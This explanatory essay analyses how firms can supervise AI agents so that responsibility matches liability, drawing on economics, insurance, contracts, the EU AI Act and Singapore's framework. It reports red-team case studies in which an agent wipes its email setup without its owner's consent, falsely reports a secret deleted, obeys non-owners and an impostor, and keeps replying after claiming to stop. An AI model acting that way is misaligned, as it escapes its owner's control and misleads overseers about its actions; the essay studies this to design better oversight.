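
In a 1997 article, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, a board of directors has the formal authority to choose a new factory site, but if only the engineers have studied the sites, the board will usually accept their choice, so the engineers have the real authority.

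Their model explains why the person with the right to decide so often says yes. A boss and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is good. The boss succeeds with probability E and then picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If she fails, the subordinate may still know the answer, with probability e, and proposes the project he likes best. That project is also best for her with probability α, and otherwise worth nothing to her. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

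E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

An uninformed boss accepts the proposal because picking a project blindly could be disastrous and rejecting everything would gain her nothing. She keeps the formal right to refuse, but has real authority only in the fraction E of cases she understands herself.

Marta is in the same position. If she has looked into 40 of the day's 200 proposals, she has real authority over those 40. Approving each of the other 160 unread is sensible, because 99 out of 100 proposals are right and rejecting one at random would probably block a good action. But her name is on all 200 approvals, so anyone who later reads the log will see a human decision behind each one.

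Aghion and Tirole identified overload and urgency as two of the things that give subordinates more real authority, and an AI agent that works quickly around the clock creates both. They also thought a boss could benefit from interfering less, because subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. This argument applies less well to AI agents, which do not become discouraged. A firm therefore loses less by overruling an agent than by overruling an employee, and keeping real authority mainly requires the supervisor's time.

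### What the firm cannot see

The firm may have to pay for the whole loss, so with the worse agent it would gain 37 euros from each check after paying for Marta's time. It can order her to check everything, but it sees only that she clicked "approve". Economists call this problem moral hazard, which arises when one party chooses how careful to be and another bears most of the consequences but cannot observe that care.

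A manager can learn from the results some of what the clicks don't show. With the worse agent, a supervisor who somehow checked all 200 actions would miss no errors on 67% of days, and one who checked nothing would miss none on 13%. A manager could tell them apart within a couple of weeks. With the better agent, the figures are 96% and 82%, and the manager might need months, even if every error were discovered immediately.

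Suppose the firm offers a bonus for each day without a missed error, and Marta has no other reason to check. To make a full day's checking worth her 600 euros of effort, the bonus would have to be about 1,100 euros with the worse agent and 4,200 euros with the better one. With the better agent, a day's checking prevents only 800 euros of losses, so no sensible firm would offer the 4,200-euro bonus.

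Firms can more easily reward what they can count, such as the number of refunds processed. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding one part of a job can draw effort away from parts that the employer cannot measure. The software company's target counted merged pull requests, and the count would be the same whether or not reviewers had read the code. Pull requests became larger rather than smaller, which is evidence against crude gaming such as splitting up work to raise the count. But nobody had set a target for how thoroughly people reviewed them.

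### Losses larger than the firm

A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so liability for a very large loss gives a small firm little extra reason to be careful. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 5 million euros, and a precaution costing 10,000 euros a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an average of 25,000 euros of harm a year, so it is worth taking. But a start-up with 500,000 euros in assets can lose only a tenth of the 5 million. The precaution saves the start-up an average of only 2,500 euros a year, so the start-up probably won't take it. An established firm with 50 million euros in assets would take the precaution.

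An employee's assets are usually even smaller. Marta might be able to pay for one 5,000-euro mistake, but not for a day on which the agent misinforms thousands of customers. Once damages would take everything she has, raising them further doesn't affect how much she supervises. It could instead lead people like her to refuse the job or demand higher pay for the risk.

### Insurance and its exclusions

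Insurance can pay victims whom a small firm could not, but it also reduces the firm's own gain from being careful. Suppose an insured firm must pay the first 1,000 euros of each loss. With the worse agent, a check now saves the firm 8 euros, which is still more than the 3 euros it costs. With the better agent, a check saves the firm only 80 cents, so the firm stops ordering checks that would have saved it 4 euros each without insurance.

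An insurer can restore some of the incentive to supervise by inspecting a firm's controls and charging careful firms less. To do this, it must be able to judge the controls, and insurers have few past claims involving AI agents to learn from.

Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought permission from US regulators to offer policies with AI exclusions. Berkley's wording was especially broad and applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG told the newspaper it had no plans to apply its exclusions at that time.

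Firms can still insure against AI errors despite these exclusions. Each insurer decides whether to add Verisk's clauses to a policy. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so even without the clauses, many would not have paid for false refund emails that cost customers only money. A firm would seek that cover from professional or technology liability insurance, where an exclusion would matter more. In 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to offer specialised cover for losses from underperforming AI tools through a company called Armilla.

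The effect of an insurance exclusion on supervision can depend on the firm's wealth. A rich firm that loses its cover bears the full loss again, so it has more reason to check. A poor firm may go bankrupt after a serious error and leave its victims unpaid, so losing cover gives it little more reason to be careful.

### Contracts that move the loss

A retailer's contract with the supplier of an AI agent often prevents it from recovering what it pays customers for the agent's mistakes. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), suppliers usually provide such software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, so the business using it bears the loss if an agent wrongly authorises a payment or misprices a product.

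A supplier that does accept some liability usually limits the amount. The trade publication Reworked reports that major AI providers typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. If Marta's firm pays 1,000 euros a month for its agent, the cap is 12,000 euros, little more than the worse agent loses in one day without checks. Customers will look for ways around such caps. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to buy ten chairs at $100 each but buys one chair 1,000 times. The customer might argue that the provider was grossly negligent, to recover more than the cap.

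The wording that makes business customers "solely responsible" matches new terms from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, though Dickinson Wright does not name the provider. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* quotes the clause under which customers "assume any and all risks" of the AI features. Businesses could not negotiate the terms, and Meta would treat continued use of its products as acceptance.

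Those terms were not in force when Dickinson Wright's article appeared on 9 November 2026. Meta had postponed them to 20 November, and by 6 November it had paused them and kept its existing rules, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (2026). *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) confirms that they would not take effect as scheduled.

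The pause protects business customers less than it might seem to, because the older terms also move losses to them. Meta's commercial terms dated March 2024, archived by ConductAtlas, require a business to indemnify Meta, meaning cover its losses, if anyone brings a claim against Meta over the business's "services, actions, content or information" on Meta's products. National Law Review describes separate terms for Meta's business AI, under which customers indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of its AI agents.

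An indemnity does not stop a victim from suing anyone. It is a promise between two companies about which of them will finally pay, and the victim never agreed to it. Suppose a retailer's agent, supplied by Meta, gives a shopper false information that costs the shopper 10,000 euros:

- If the shopper sues the retailer and wins, the retailer pays. The retailer cannot use its contract with Meta as a defence against the shopper.
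- If the shopper has a valid claim against Meta and wins, Meta pays the shopper and can then demand the 10,000 euros from the retailer, provided that the indemnity is enforceable.
- If the retailer is bankrupt, Meta still owes the shopper the money and will probably never get it back.

A disclaimer or a damages cap works differently because it limits what the retailer itself can claim from its supplier, and the retailer did agree to that limit.

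A developer that could halve the worse agent's error rate would save Marta's firm 5,000 euros a day if nobody checked the agent's work. When the customer bears the loss, the developer gains from this improvement only if customers notice it and will pay for it. In theory, it need not matter which company bears the loss, because if customers knew how often each agent failed and could bargain freely, a developer with a careless product would have to charge less for it and would lose money even if it never paid damages. But a retailer that accepts standard terms by continuing to use a product does not bargain, and it can seldom judge a model's error rate in advance.

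Legislators can make some protections impossible to waive by contract. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses a US rule, enacted in 49 states, that lets customers reverse certain mistaken transactions made through automated agents. Customers may lose that right if they had the chance to correct the error and did not. Providers cannot remove the right with a disclaimer, so they have a reason to add a step where people can catch mistakes.

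Providers can also use a contract to make customers supervise. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) advises suppliers of agents to list the points at which a human must review or approve an action, partly because the supplier could otherwise be held responsible for what the agent does. This is reasonable if the customer can do the reviewing. If Marta's firm signed such a contract for all 200 daily actions and had only Marta to review them, she would have to leave at least 40 waiting each day or approve some without a proper check. If one of those approved actions was wrong, the supplier could point to the log and say that a human had authorised it.

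## How can supervision be designed so that responsibility is felt where liability falls?

For employees to feel responsible for the mistakes their firm is liable for, the firm has to work out which of them could prevent each kind of mistake, then give those people the means and a reason to do so. If it only requires more approvals, it may log more names without making anyone more careful.

### What the EU AI Act requires

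The European Union's AI Act deals with supervision mainly in two articles, which cover only "high-risk" systems. Article 14 binds the provider, which is roughly the developer. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias.

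Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The version on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, which predates amendments of July 2026, also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer.

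Neither article applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the July amendments (the Digital Omnibus) postponed the rules for systems listed in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls the new schedule the most important practical change. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as National Law Review notes. Writing refund emails is probably not on the list, so even a European retailer that uses an agent for it might owe neither duty.

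The Act does not define "effective" oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set a standard for effectiveness, or for judging when an overseer recognises automation bias. An inspector can confirm that an employee attended a course on automation bias, but the employee may still approve everything when busy. Laux criticised the European Commission's original proposal for not specifying which qualifications overseers need. The two articles still don't specify them, and they set no minimum time per decision. The adopted Article 14 also omits the European Parliament's proposed warning against harmful interference, so it gives overseers the power to override a system without guidance on when not to.

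Firms may fill these gaps with paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* warns that teams assume an organisational chart satisfies Article 26. A chart can show who reports to whom, but not whether anyone on it knows how to stop the system.

### What Singapore recommends

Singapore's IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and released version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework advises organisations that deploy AI agents. The digital ministry (MDDI) presents it as guidance in its announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, so it creates no legal duties of its own.

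IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data the agents may access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and security teams look for weaknesses. Users follow the policies, attend training and report faults.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC gave an example from its Singapore office, where agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper oversight, and staff must review a draft before using it. The team that built the system monitors changes to the underlying model so users don't have to. A similar arrangement at the retailer would protect an employee whose sound instruction stopped working after a model update.

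The framework recommends giving every agent a unique identity tied to an owner, which can be a human user, a department or another agent that supervises it. A department cannot feel responsible, though, and a supervising agent still needs a human who is responsible for it. IMDA also recommends monitoring how often supervisors override agents and how quickly they respond, but does not say what rate or speed should cause concern.

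### When several people give the instructions

Even an agent with a named owner may obey other people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a server. Each agent had an owner who configured it and could change its permissions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

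A researcher named Natalie gave an agent called Ash a secret and later asked Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, and eventually offered to reset its whole email account. Natalie approved this twice. Ash wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone, but Ash's owner, Chris, could still see the message on the email provider's website. No one had consulted him, and he had to reinstall the software by hand.

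Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Chris, the agent Ash, the makers of the agent software or the developer of the model, and leave the question open. What each person knew and could control helps to narrow it down. Natalie knew that a reset was coming and could have declined it. Chris owned Ash and could have restricted its access beforehand, but he did not know about the request in time to intervene.

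Other agents also ran commands and moved files for people who had no authority over them, accepting almost anyone whose request did not look harmful. Ash gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. In another case, it accepted orders from someone posing as its owner. Shapira and colleagues explain that the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they served, and tended to satisfy whoever made the most urgent, recent or forceful request.

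Ash did defer to Chris when he was present. Under pressure from another researcher, Ash spent more than an hour promising to leave a chat server. When Chris told Ash that the server belonged to it, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

In these case studies, researchers were trying to break early systems with unusually wide permissions, so the results show that such failures happen but not how often. Still, a company's agent also receives messages from customers, suppliers and colleagues, any of which can contain what looks like an instruction.

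For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance practitioners and drew on a survey of 370 executives. Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software. Interviewees described employees using simple tools to create thousands of agents within a company, often with no clear owner. An agent usually runs with its creator's access rights. If a hospital employee who may see patient records shares an agent with a colleague who may not, the colleague can see the records through the agent. The creator, the colleague and whoever set up the access rules then share responsibility, though perhaps none of them noticed the problem.

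### How much evidence is there?

Most advice on governing agents has little experimental support of its own. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed works published up to 2025. Nearly all were conceptual, legal or technical proposals, and the review labels none of them an experiment. Its search terms would have missed much of the psychology of automation, which provides some of the best evidence.

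| Design choice | Closest evidence | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A named human owner | Accountability for accuracy reduced students' errors with an automated aid, but had no significant effect on pilots | Whether naming an owner for an agent has the same effect |
| Presenting the agent as a tool | Wiles's experiment with randomly assigned labels | Whether changing an established label helps |
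| Approval only for costly or irreversible actions | Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Whether fewer requests would have kept them attentive |
| A written reason | Experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments | Whether a reason for each approval improves the checking of agents |
| Planted errors | The same testers' refusals of a planted command | Whether planting errors makes people more careful |
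| A limit on agents per person | Human review became less common at a software company as output tripled | What the limit should be |
| Rules on escalation | Managers asked for a second review less often when it could cost them | Whether a rule produces better first reviews |
| Handover records | Case studies of agents influencing each other | Whether records change how people supervise |

### A named owner

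When an agent has a named owner, colleagues know whom to call, and an owner who expects questions about the agent has a reason to look for problems early. Almost all the practitioners Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a register of agents that lists each one's owner, where it runs and whether it is still active. Ownership should also expire unless someone renews it, because otherwise the register will list more and more owners who have changed jobs. Laux includes "periodical mandates" among his principles for oversight in public institutions, and the idea suits companies too.

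Naming an owner for an agent prevents mistakes only if the owner has the time, information and power to supervise it. Someone who owns 40 agents on top of a full-time job will learn about most problems from complaints. An owner who sees only an agent's own reports would have believed Ash's claim that the secret was gone. An owner who has to ask another department to switch off an agent may watch it do harm while waiting for a reply.

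If any of these is missing, naming an owner does little to prevent the accident but still gives investigators someone to question. The owner becomes a moral crumple zone. Naming an owner anyway is tempting for a firm, because adding a name to a register costs nothing, while an hour a day of supervision costs wages. But it defeats the purpose of the register, because employees who learn that owners get blame without power have a good reason not to register their agents.

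A firm can test whether an agent's owner has real power over the agent by asking the owner to stop it on an ordinary working day. If stopping it takes three phone calls, the firm should change who controls the agent before holding the owner responsible for what it does.

### Calling it a tool

Presenting an agent as a tool is meant to remind supervisors that they must check its work. In Wiles's experiment, the "AI employee" label made reviews worse only among managers whose firms already listed agents on an org chart, so a firm that has never given an agent a job title may gain little from changing what it calls its agents. In a firm that has, managers may keep treating the agent as a colleague even if a new policy changes the label. IMDA also warns that a humanlike design can influence overseers, and an agent with a human name and a chatty style will probably seem like a colleague under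 any label.

The register of agents and the staff chart can easily become the same document. It seems safer to list agents as software under their human owners than to put them on the chart alongside staff, although Wiles's experiment did not compare the two.

Calling an agent a "tool" can also mislead people. They don't expect a spreadsheet to do anything overnight, so an employee who thinks of an agent the same way may leave it running with no one on duty.

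### Saving approval for what is hard to undo

Supervisors who see fewer requests have more time and, if fatigue works as Anthropic suspects, more attention for each one. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, unusual behaviour and irreversible steps such as deleting data, making payments and sending communications. It also advises firms to deny an action by default when the approver is unreachable, so an agent that needs a decision overnight would have to wait until the approver is available.

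In the framework, the Chinese technology company Tencent describes how it applies this to its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely but needs permission to change them, which lasts for one session. Users can also permanently approve a type of command. If an automatic monitor flags a later command of that type as suspicious, the system can ask again. This spares users many requests, but a permanent approval also covers commands they have never seen, so they rely on the monitor to flag the suspicious ones.

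The main weakness of such rules is that harm can build up from small actions. A rule that holds every refund above $100 would let through 18,000 refunds of $30 each, worth $540,000. The limit therefore has to apply to the running total as well as to each action. Approval can also come too late. The recruitment software company X0PA has people approve shortlists and final selections, which is sensible, but a recruiter who sees only the shortlist can't restore a good candidate whom the software left off.

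### A short written reason

IMDA suggests that firms require a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. People who know they must give a reason may look for one before they decide, when accountability is most likely to help.

The rule covers approvals as well as rejections. If only rejections needed a reason, approving would be quicker and safer, and the rule would encourage the rubber-stamping it was meant to prevent.

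A vague question will produce vague answers such as "Looks fine." A better one is "What did you check besides the agent's summary, and what did you find?" A reviewer might answer, "I compared 20 emails with the order records, and all 20 customers were due a refund." A manager can verify that later. But reviewers may start to paste in the same sentence every time, or ask an AI to write it. Writing answers for 200 approvals a day, at two minutes each, would also take nearly seven hours, so this measure is practical only if the firm has already cut the number of approvals.

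### Planted errors

Real errors are a poor measure of a supervisor's attention when an agent makes few of them. The better agent from the earlier example proposes 200 actions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, so it makes about four errors in 20 working days. If the firm plants two more errors a day, it has 40 cases with a known right answer over the same period. It could then easily tell within the month whether a supervisor catches 80% of errors or 17%, because the first would find about 32 of the planted errors and the second about seven.

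Planted errors might also keep supervisors alert by giving them reason to expect to find something. Airports do this with security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's testers did not know about the planted command, so their results can't show whether people check more carefully when they expect one.

A firm that plants errors to test its supervisors must make sure that those errors cannot take effect if approved. It also has to count false alarms, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. If the planted errors all look alike, supervisors will learn to spot those and miss the real ones. If supervisors are punished for missing a planted error, they may reject good actions to be safe. The firm should first treat a low score on these tests as a sign that the person has too many approvals to read.

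This is still a better measure than the override rates and response times that IMDA proposes. A supervisor may rarely override an agent because the agent is rarely wrong. IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" supervisors whose decisions differ from their colleagues', but in a team that approves everything, the outlier may be the only one who reads the requests.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

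A limit protects the supervisor's time, but the number of agents is the wrong thing to count. One agent may ask for approval twice a day and another 200 times. A firm can estimate the limit as

number of agents = minutes available ÷ (requests per agent × minutes per request).

Someone with four hours a day for reviews can supervise four agents if each agent sends 12 requests a day that take five minutes each to review (240 ÷ 60 = 4). If a faster model doubles the number of requests, the limit falls to two. The firm should recalculate the limit whenever an agent gets faster or takes on new work.

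The calculation uses averages, but problems often occur together. A faulty customer database could cause all four agents to make mistakes in the same hour. A fixed limit is also easy to evade by having one agent direct several others. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent's work becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and recommends automatic monitoring alongside human oversight. This monitoring helps only if someone has time to respond to the alerts.

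### Escalation after a review

Supervisors need a way to pass on cases they can't judge, but they can also use it to avoid the work. In Wiles's experiment, putting a price on needless requests roughly halved the number of managers who asked for a second reviewer, but a price may also discourage necessary requests.

A rule could achieve much the same without a price. The first reviewer would record what they had checked and which question they could not answer, and would remain responsible for the case until a second reviewer accepted it. The second reviewer would then know what to examine. But under time pressure, reviewers might approve a doubtful case rather than fill in a form to escalate it.

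A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers work separately. The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires this for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. If each of two reviewers independently catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. If each is less careful because of the other and catches only half, they catch 75%, fewer than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

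A second opinion can also fail when both reviewers rely on the same source. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both rejected it, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation. They were right, but both had verified the owner's identity through one of the allegedly compromised accounts. Two human reviewers who read the same agent-written summary could agree for equally poor reasons.

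### Records of what one agent told another

When several agents work in a chain, it can be hard to trace an instruction back to the person who gave it. In another case reported by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to save a link to a document of rules that the researcher could still edit. Later changes to the document led Ash to remove people from the chat server. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked. An investigator who looked only at the second agent would not find out who controlled the rules.

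A useful record therefore includes who or what gave the instruction, on whose behalf the agent was acting, what it passed on, and which permissions it had at that moment. Practitioners told Elsayed and Jones that they wanted this kind of context, along with maps of how agents connect. In the survey, 76.1% of executives rated audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. They may be right to rank safeguards higher, because a record helps to assign responsibility afterwards but does not stop the agent.

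The records should come from the systems the agent acted on, since agents can misreport what they did. An agent's written reasoning can also be unreliable, although some practitioners value it as a "gold-mine" for finding faults. Firms should consider keeping the records for longer than the six-month minimum in Article 26, since a customer may sue after that.

### The refund emails, redesigned

Suppose the retailer's system is an agent that reads the order database, decides which customers need a message, and writes to them. The numbers below are illustrative.

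The IT manager lets the agent read orders and place drafts in a queue, but not change an order, issue a refund or send anything itself. The employee who writes the instruction can't widen these permissions, which expire when the campaign ends. Ordinary software compares every draft with the order database and holds back any that mentions a refund or cancellation not recorded for that order. This check alone would probably have stopped most of the false messages, as long as the order records were correct.

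**Approval.** The employee tries the instruction on ten test addresses. A colleague then reviews 60 drafts that the queue picks at random, along with any unusual ones, and records what they compared. At a minute per draft, the sample takes an hour. The queue also plants two errors, which it deletes before sending. If one real draft in 20 is false, a reviewer who catches 80% of the false drafts they read has a 91% chance of noticing at least one. That chance falls to 38% if one in 100 is false. The sample is therefore likely to reveal a mistake that affects most of the messages, but it will often miss rare ones.

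To limit volume, the mail server sends 100 messages and waits two hours for replies before it releases the rest at up to 500 an hour. The original system sent at least 50 a minute. If the same mistake had passed every earlier check, and staff had acted on the first complaints, it would have reached 100 customers instead of more than 18,000. The limit also slows legitimate campaigns, and one of 18,000 messages would take about a day and a half. For a safety recall, the head of customer service could raise the limit and would answer for that decision.

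The employee, the reviewer and the help desk's shift leader can each stop the queue without asking anyone, and nobody faces a penalty for stopping it needlessly. The queue also stops automatically if three of the first 100 customers complain or if nobody is on duty. The stop has to take effect on the mail server, because an agent may not stop when it says it will. One agent, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding but kept replying.

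| Who | What they control | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Head of customer service | Deadlines, staffing and exceptions to the limit | Whether the task suits an agent and the reviewers have enough time |
| IT manager | Access, the sending limit and model updates | What the agent can reach, and a new test after each update |
| Employee | The instruction | Its wording and the tests |
| Reviewer | The release of each batch | The sample and the written reason, but not every message |
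| Shift leader | The stop button during the shift | Acting on complaints |

The table settles responsibility only inside the company, but it helps because each person answers for something they can see and change. The retailer could test the whole design by randomly assigning campaigns to the old or new process and comparing how many planted errors get through each.
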